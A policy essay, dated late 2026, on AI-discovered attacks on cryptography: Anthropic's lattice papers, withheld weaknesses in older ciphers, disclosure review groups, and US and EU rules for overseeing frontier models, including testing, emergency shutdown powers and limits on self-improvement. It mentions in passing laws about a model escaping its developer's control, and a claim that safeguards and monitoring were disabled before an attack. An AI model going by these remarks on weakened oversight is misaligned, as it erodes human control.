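On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. The most important paper concerned the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns keep the keys short and the calculations fast. Unstructured lattices lack these patterns, so they are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit.

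The paper gives a method for a quantum computer that solves some of these structured problems in what mathematicians call quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows much more slowly than with earlier methods as the problem gets larger. As with the October method for multiplying matrices, this does not make it faster at the sizes that people use. Suppose, with invented figures, that for a problem of size n the old and new methods need

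old: 2^(0.3n) steps

new: 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²) steps

At n = 1,000, the old method takes 2³⁰⁰ steps and the new one about 2⁹⁹³, so the new one is far slower. The two are about equal at n = 5,000. At n = 10,000, the new method is far faster, taking about 2¹⁷⁶⁶ steps compared with 2³⁰⁰⁰ for the old one.

The real method is similarly impractical. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. But later work could reduce the number of steps. If someone cut the 10 in the example to 2, the new method would need about 2¹⁹⁹ steps at n = 1,000 and would beat the old one, though nobody could run either. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake, quoted by The Block, noted that such large constants have tended to disappear in the past.

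Anthropic shared drafts with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also with the US government. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a workshop on lattices the next day, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers in the field learned of the finding after the workshop. Anthropic chose what to publish and when. The cryptographers could advise the company, but no report suggests that they could have stopped publication.

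The two weeks gave reviewers time to work out what the result meant, but the secret began to leak before they had finished. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells". *Nature* reported the rumours on 26 November. Early on 29 November, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the website of a new group of cryptographers, and by midday the post had 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis then explained that the group was independent and that the post was not an announcement.

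That day Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano and had been briefed on the paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and posting one lets a person prove later that they already knew the text. Hoskinson had added no random characters, so anyone could compute the hashes of likely titles until one matched. thezvi records in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that somebody had found the title this way by 7:10 the next morning, about 11 hours before Anthropic published the papers.

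By then the rumours were far from the truth. Elon Musk said he had heard that a leading AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking. The lattice papers do not affect RSA. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the speculation. There is no evidence that Anthropic encouraged the rumours, but a company whose share price can rise because people fear its discoveries should not be the only one deciding when to correct such rumours.

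The mathematician Elliot Glazer, quoted by thezvi, argued that a harmless result had never needed secrecy and that withholding it for weeks had caused the panic. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Both complaints have merit. Once the rumours had spread, Anthropic could have announced the date on which it would publish theoretical work on lattices and said that the work did not endanger any system in use. The announcement would have given attackers almost no useful information.

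A general reassurance would have been harder to give, because OpenAI and Anthropic had also found weaknesses in encryption that people do use, and Anthropic may already have known of its own. According to thezvi, another false claim spread on 4 December, that somebody had proved ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied it outright. Such a denial is helpful once, but if a company with real secrets denies every false rumour, people will take its silence about the next one as confirmation, and so narrow down what the secrets are.

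Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* suggests that review groups issue short, dated statements of what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do. Space agencies did something similar in February 2025, when the European Space Agency's estimate of the chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth fell from 2.8% to 0.001% within a week. Statements on a fixed schedule would also reveal less than denials prompted by rumours, because their timing would carry no information.

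### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Weis's link led to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which 21 cryptographers and computer scientists set up that weekend. Its stated purpose is to advise on disclosing a break, telling those affected and preparing systems for future breaks. Fourteen of the members listed in IT之家's *松口气* (2026) work at American universities, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT. Others work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. The members do not represent their employers.

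Unlike AGMAI, the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI, CIRG consists largely of people who know which systems a result might affect. Some of them also have interests in those systems. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both standards the group had to assess, and several members have ties to cryptocurrency companies. Leading lattice experts with no stake in any lattice scheme would be hard to find, so the sensible protection is to publish members' interests alongside the assessment.

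CIRG published its first assessment on the evening of 30 November, together with Anthropic's papers. It found that breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA with the new method would take far more computing than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. However, the group expected researchers to improve the attack. Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says* notes that nobody yet knows whether improvements could threaten the standards.

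The group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to use the highest security level that each application can support, to combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them, and to build systems whose ciphers can be replaced quickly. CIRG asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of schemes, even if some are less efficient.

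Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about its own result, though it added that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen. The agreement is more convincing because the papers are public and anyone can test them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts blamed needless panic "online and in boardrooms" on the lack of information beforehand. CIRG had existed for two days when it issued its assessment, so it could hardly have prevented that. CIRG could do more next time if companies contacted it before rumours started.

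### December 2026: the withheld findings

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the US government issued a more serious warning about discoveries that nobody had published. The NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once, and to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix immediately. It described the AI companies' discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat". In a separate joint statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are consistent, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but people who read only the first would have formed quite a different impression from people who read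 only the second.

The agencies did not name the companies or the affected methods, but a US official confirmed that the warning concerned a discovery separate from the lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others joined the two AI companies that evening in supporting the government's call.

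Later that week, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or when they made the discoveries.

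The government therefore learned first, and the operators of its most sensitive systems learned later, on the same day as the rest of the public. The large technology companies must have known something by then, since their statement was ready within hours. No published source shows whether the companies or the government made the final decision on what to reveal, and the joint statement mentions no independent reviewer. thezvi notes that the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticised how the authorities and companies communicated. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the weaknesses only cut the work of an attack by a factor of ten or make one practical.

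The companies could not fully conceal which systems were vulnerable. The joint statement rules out the new standards as the target, which leaves the older systems. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, and anyone looking for the weakness could take that as a hint. Defenders cannot publicly abandon a cipher without drawing attention to it, so secrecy can hide the method of attack for longer than it can hide the target.

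This may still be worthwhile, because an operator who needs to replace a cipher must know which one to replace but does not need to know how to attack it. The question is how long the method will stay secret. Suppose that there is a 3% chance each month that somebody steals, leaks or rediscovers it. After m months, the chance that it is out is

1 − 0.97^m

OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward the date for changing their own encryption to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. If the monthly chance of exposure is close to 3%, the chance is about 19% over the seven months to the end of that period, and about 78% over the 49 months until the government's 2030 deadline for its most important systems. In that case, withholding the method can protect organisations that hurry, but not those that keep to the old timetable.

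Telling the NSA first also creates a conflict of interest. The agency protects American systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications and could use an unpublished attack to do so. Foreign hospitals and banks use much of the same cryptography, and the joint statement mentions no other government. An American company has good reasons to tell its own government first, but the arrangement would be easier to trust if cryptographers who did not work for that government had also seen the findings.

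### OpenAI's "need to know" rule

On the day the lattice papers appeared, *The Information* reported a message from Mark Chen restricting cryptography work at OpenAI. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and compared the danger with the PHP flaws. According to *The Free Press Journal*, lattice cryptography was among the areas Chen listed. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the message, and the restriction did not end the company's cryptography research.

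Under the rule, fewer people can leak a finding, and a curious employee is less likely to produce one by accident. But an employee who knows nothing about the restricted work may not recognise that a problem in number theory is close to it. The rule also limits how many people can object if managers misjudge a finding. OpenAI could reduce both risks by naming a few specialists whom any employee can consult about a doubtful problem before running it, and by letting at least one outside cryptographer see the restricted work.

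In the joint statement, both companies also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models, including those they sell, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would hinder attackers, but also the academic cryptographers who test that cryptography for the public's benefit.

### Two earlier attempts at restraint

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong cryptography, which governments had largely kept to themselves. The NSA feared that the papers would help foreign powers protect their own communications or attack American ones. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included academics and the NSA's general counsel.

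In 1981 the group proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted. If the author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five would advise them. The NSA would appoint two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could ignore the advice. The computer scientist George Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that even voluntary review would discourage research, and that the NSA should protect the country by staying ahead of others.

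Some researchers did send their papers to the NSA, which objected to few of them. The arrangement depended on the goodwill of everybody who held a copy. In 1989, the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and Xerox held it back, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. AI companies can keep a secret more easily, because fewer people hold it and they work under contract, but any of those people, or someone who steals from them, could still reveal it.

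The committee was the proposal's best feature because an author could take a dispute to it rather than to the agency that wanted the paper changed. There was no public equivalent of the committee when the December findings were handled.

The second precedent comes from biology. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity examined both papers before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

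The journals waited, and flu researchers around the world suspended similar experiments. But nobody found a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting made up mostly of flu specialists favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The researchers revised their papers to make it clearer that the airborne virus had been less deadly to the ferrets than many people had assumed. On 30 March, the US board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

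The board could only advise, but it delayed publication for months because the journals respected it and had not yet printed anything. An AI company can publish on its own website within minutes, so an advisory board for mathematics would have influence only if the company agreed in advance to wait for its advice. The board changed its mind partly because it received better evidence, which is a reason to start with a temporary restriction. Six members voted against Fouchier's paper, so well-informed people can see the same evidence and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

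Partial publication may work better in cryptography than it did for flu. Scientists watching for dangerous flu strains wanted to know which mutations to look for, and the board had wanted to remove those details. A bank can replace a cipher without learning how to attack it. But the cryptographers who design the replacement need the attack method to check that their own scheme does not share the weakness.

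### Open research and its limits

Two days after the government's warning, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued that attempts to break cryptography strengthen it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The companies' joint statement cites her point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing, but she does think they make adaptable defences more urgent.

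Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, wants the companies to share more. In an article of 20 November, ten days before the lattice papers came out, Peikert asked them to publish failed attacks and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to use them properly. Peikert argued that without information about failed attacks, people may abandon schemes that "aren't actually vulnerable".

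Failed attacks are useful evidence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a serious flaw, and that an AI system would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If the system searches and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.94 ≈ 4%

If the company keeps the failure to itself, everyone else still has to plan for 10%. They may spend money replacing a sound scheme, or choose a worse one that the system never tested. CIRG made the same request as Peikert and also asked the companies to report how much effort they had put into each system.

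The more cryptographic schemes a company says its model failed to break, the more it reveals about those it leaves out. If it reports failures on 19 of the 20 most common schemes, readers will suspect that the model broke the twentieth. The company could make such inferences less reliable by reporting on a fixed schedule, some months late, and by always leaving out a few schemes chosen at random.

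The case for restriction is strongest for a practical attack on a system that people cannot replace quickly. Goldwasser's argument that adversaries will find such attacks anyway is a reason to look for weaknesses and warn defenders. It gives less support to publishing the method at once, because an adversary who would have needed another year to find it would get it immediately. How much a delay helps depends on how far the finder is ahead of adversaries. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third company with a comparable system could do the same, though it is less clear that a criminal group could.

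Treating the search for weaknesses and their publication as separate decisions resolves much of the disagreement. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, the MIT cryptographer who hosted the November workshop and also belongs to CIRG, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography. A company can do that and still withhold the details of a working attack. People still disagree about who else should see those details. If outside cryptographers had the companies' strongest models, as Peikert wants, they could find the same weaknesses, and each would then have to decide whether to publish them.

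The companies could give a small number of outside cryptographers access on secure computers, on condition that they disclose any practical attack through an agreed procedure. After a short review, the companies could publish theoretical results, failed attacks, and attacks on schemes that nobody uses. If a weakness affects a system in use, they could publicly tell defenders which cipher to replace and by what date, and promise to publish the method after that date, or sooner if someone else finds it. A fixed date would put pressure on slow organisations, as Project Zero's 90-day deadline does on software developers, and would eventually let cryptographers learn from the attack. The joint statement of December gives no date for publishing the methods.

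## What governments can require or block

A supervising council has power only over the companies that accept it, whereas a legislature can bind every company that operates in its territory. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that make the owners of the strongest AI models assess risks and report on them. As of early December 2026, none of these laws requires a company to get permission before it trains such a model, gives it a problem or publishes a theorem.

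### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code requires a safety framework and a report on each model. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Mathematics is not on the list, although an ability to break ciphers could count towards cyberattack risk.

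Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. But a developer that has completed the required paperwork can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

The EU AI Act mostly does not cover internal use. It excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, as well as models built solely for scientific research. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if no outside product depends on them and they do not affect people's rights. Most of the Act therefore probably did not apply to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model while it stayed inside the company, though some duties can begin before a model goes on the market if the company plans to sell it in Europe.

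American states have concentrated on disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which legislators emphasised transparency more and liability less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of such models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

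SB 53 does apply to internal use. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it extensively in-house. The company must also send the state's emergency agency a summary of any catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A project as quick as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run could begin and end between two summaries. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is probably less than that run cost.

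New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office to oversee them. Legislators removed a clause that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause was the closest either state came to a power to block a release. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which suggests that they did not expect it to burden them much.

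These laws cover a model based on the computing power used to train it, regardless of its abilities. A large mathematics-discovering system would be covered, but a smaller one that became equally capable through better training methods would not. The definition of harm is a bigger problem. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a "single incident". Under SB 53, the model must also have helped somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A model that discovers a theorem has done none of these things if a criminal uses the published result to forge digital signatures.

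### Review by the White House

Federal review of powerful models began as a voluntary process under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to give government agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A model that proved theorems but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify, and a model that the company never released would not reach the review.

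The government can restrict AI models even without a licensing law. Later that month, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the public, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. The episode shows that the executive can act quickly, but also that acting without a published standard is risky, because developers can't know what they must do to comply.

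*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had shared draft standards with the companies by late July but had not published them. The administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, Mint reported that nobody had settled how long reviews would last or how much access reviewers would get.

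Trump has resisted turning any of this into law. In September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. He preferred an agreement with the industry on safety principles, which he called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. In October the White House nevertheless set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

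Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) give that deadline in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and also write that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, a company now needs the White House's tolerance to release a powerful model, even though no statute requires it. The company does not seem to need that tolerance to use the model internally.

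The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, is the government's main civilian tester of AI models. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one blueprint for federal oversight, warns that a required assessment would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The office would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The commentary adds that because only about five companies work at the frontier, the government might get faster and more independent testing by doing it itself than by waiting for a private industry of assessors to develop.

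### The bills before Congress

Three serious proposals would put federal oversight into law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats would therefore need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

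The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July, relies on private verifiers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a government-licensed, independent verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove the Navier–Stokes result, so a verifier that found a risk at the start of a similar run and used the full 72 hours could make its referral when the run was about four-fifths finished.

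The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a provisional order, which lasts 45 days and needs only a preliminary finding, and a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a full written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

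The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would also require verifiers to accept a model's safeguards if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This expected-value rule leaves out the option of waiting, so a verifier who applied it literally could approve a project that a short test would have made much safer.

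The July text suits mathematics better than SB 53 does, because its list of dangers includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. A new attack on a common cipher might well qualify. However, the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and nobody has foreseen the discoveries that worry people most.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. Others objected to its effect on the states. Bullock had already judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the broader draft behind the bill would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Trahan's November revision overrides only weaker state laws and adds disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte has not signed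 on to the revision, which still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a full licensing law. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a stated level of human oversight. The sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, one of whom describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs,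 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act has a serious timing problem. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, evaluators would not test models before internal use until about July 2028.

### Anthropic's proposals

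Anthropic has offered Congress two different proposals for AI law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating privately. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic later promised to rewrite that wording.

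Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. The June export controls make this plausible, because the Commerce Department acted first and left critics to sue, whereas under the draft the government would have to win in court before acting. The delay might be short, but a company could run a model or publish a paper before the judge ruled. However, requiring a court's approval would better protect companies from an administration that wants to punish them for political reasons.

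The FRONTIER Act's July text has a milder version of the same drawback. It would have made the Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not have improvised with export controls for that purpose again.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan goes well beyond the October draft because it covers training and one kind of internal use, and is not limited to emergencies.

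### One model under each regime

Suppose a company as large as OpenAI has trained a model that proves theorems. Only employees use it, and it has produced nothing known to be dangerous. Under current law, the company needs nobody's permission to use it. California would expect the company's framework and summaries to cover the model, and New York will have similar requirements from January. The EU would require little until the company prepared to sell the model, and the White House review concerns release.

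The proposals differ more, as the table shows. Where a proposal does not specify who bears the burden of proof, the table lists the side that would have to act first.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Who has to make the case | Permission for internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | No |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Approval before release | Developer | No |
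| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Secretary of Commerce | Government safety standards | Developer, except in an emergency | Government tests come first |
| Amodei's plan | Government | Risky training | Government | No, except for a wait before AI research |
| Anthropic's draft | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government | No |

Only the SAFE AI Act would involve a government employee after a model is finished but before its first internal use. But the Secretary's ordinary power to block seems to apply to release, so the evaluators' effect on internal use would depend on the standards CAISI wrote. It would also depend on whether a run like the Navier–Stokes one, with a model still in training, counted as internal use.

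Amodei's waiting period might unintentionally apply to a model that discovers mathematics. If the model found a faster way to multiply matrices and the company used it to train a successor, the model would have helped to build that successor. A regulator would have to decide whether this kind of help triggers the waiting period.

Whether a government can block this system depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. If the government has to show an imminent danger, it will fail, because nobody knows of one. Requiring the company to show that no future theorem could be dangerous would prevent deployment, since no safety case can rule out a discovery that nobody has imagined. A workable licence would therefore have to require something the company can demonstrate, such as a procedure for screening problems and restricting sensitive answers.

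Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence" on the basis of ability alone. The summary that WLRN quotes includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance". If that means performance in any one field, the ban might cover a system that settles problems mathematicians could not, but it probably wouldn't cover the model in this example if it means performance across all fields.

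### The case for requiring permission

A licensing authority can require tests that a company would otherwise skip, since the public bears most of the possible loss. Making the company liable for the whole loss would have a similar effect, but courts would struggle to apply such a rule to mathematics. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A proof fits this rule poorly because the developer intended the model to produce it, and the harm may come years later from a stranger who read it.

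Requiring permission also helps with rivalry between companies. Schiff told a technology conference in October that voluntary restraint fails because of "too much of a collective action problem". In the earlier example of two identical companies, each had reason to test only if it expected the other to do so, and a law requiring both to test would create that expectation. This argument assumes only that officials can enforce the same rule on both companies, not that they know more than the companies do.

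Some of the arrangement already exists voluntarily. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But those evaluators can only warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks and became binding when legislators wrote it into law.

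### Objections

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Fear of capture is well founded here, since Anthropic drafted its own bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a group of public critics who otherwise agree on little, including Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, signed a statement accusing the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Trump drew a different conclusion from the same behaviour, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

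Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could capture the verifiers, because each developer would hire the organisation that judges it. The July text tries to limit this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and disclose their funding, and by having Congress's auditors report on them every year, but a verifier with five possible customers would still find it hard to offend one of them. A licence that only established companies can afford is a common form of capture, but it is less likely here because the Act's heaviest duties would fall only on companies that had already spent $10 billion on AI, and so would do little to keep newcomers out.

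The lack of expertise is more serious for mathematics than for most subjects. CAISI would need people who can tell whether a lemma in number theory threatens a cipher, and those people already have offers from the companies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have given the testing to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories employ many scientists, though not mainly cryptographers. The National Security Agency has the cryptographers, but it has an interest in keeping attacks for its own use. An authority could borrow specialists from universities case by case if it dealt with only a few sensitive problems.

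Delay would do the most harm where permission was needed most often. A 30-day review before internal use would have lasted almost three times as long as the whole Navier–Stokes project. That would matter little for a pure existence theorem, but a company looking for weaknesses in a cipher might lose a month in which it could have warned defenders. Legislators are usually slow too, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. California may act before Congress. In November, a report commissioned by its governor proposed that the state should be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap AI's role in improving itself, and the governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations starting in January.

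Secrecy makes any of these powers hard to supervise. The tests that decide which models the White House reviews are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how good they are, and a company that fails one may not be able to explain why. But publishing everything would be worse if the evidence included a working attack. The FRONTIER Act's July text offers a reasonable compromise. Every emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The technical details could stay confidential without hiding that the government had used the power.

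An American licence does not bind a developer in China. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and planned to let anyone download its weights. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that the model was behind the frontier and probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities, and that China would have its own reasons to restrict a model that had them. Reuters had reported that Beijing was already considering limits. The White House was reportedly planning quicker approval for American models no more capable than the best open Chinese ones. This makes sense, because blocking them would not protect anyone from capabilities already available in the Chinese models.

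Foreign competition weakens the case for requiring permission but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example, running a test before going ahead was still worthwhile unless a rival had more than about a 77% chance of causing the same harm anyway. Governments can also lower that chance by agreement. Amodei thinks the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Inspectors could count the computers in a data centre as they counted missiles, but would find it much harder to tell which problems the computers were working on.

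## Who ought to have the final say

A legislature could give almost anyone the power to block a decision, so it needs a reason to choose one party over another. For now, the companies that own mathematics-discovering systems make nearly all the decisions, largely by default. Mathematicians, people who depend on the results, and governments all have some claim to a say in those decisions.

### Grounds for authority

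A company can claim authority because it owns the system. This gives it a strong claim to refuse, since outsiders should not normally be able to force OpenAI to train a model, pose a problem or serve a customer. Its claim to approve is weaker, because owning a chemical plant does not entitle anyone to endanger the neighbours. Ownership also counts for less in publication than in training, because the company cannot own a theorem in the way it owns its model. American patent law, for example, does not protect mathematical formulas as such, so the company can only keep the theorem secret or give it away.

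Ownership brings legal responsibility, and it is reasonable for whoever must pay for an accident to control the activity that could cause it. This argument applies better to a model that damages other people's computers than to a published theorem, because the company would rarely have to pay for the theorem's misuse. Companies may also try to avoid responsibility while keeping control. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses them of blaming their tools for human decisions. It notes that OpenAI had disabled its models' safeguards and left out routine monitoring before the July attack on Hugging Face.

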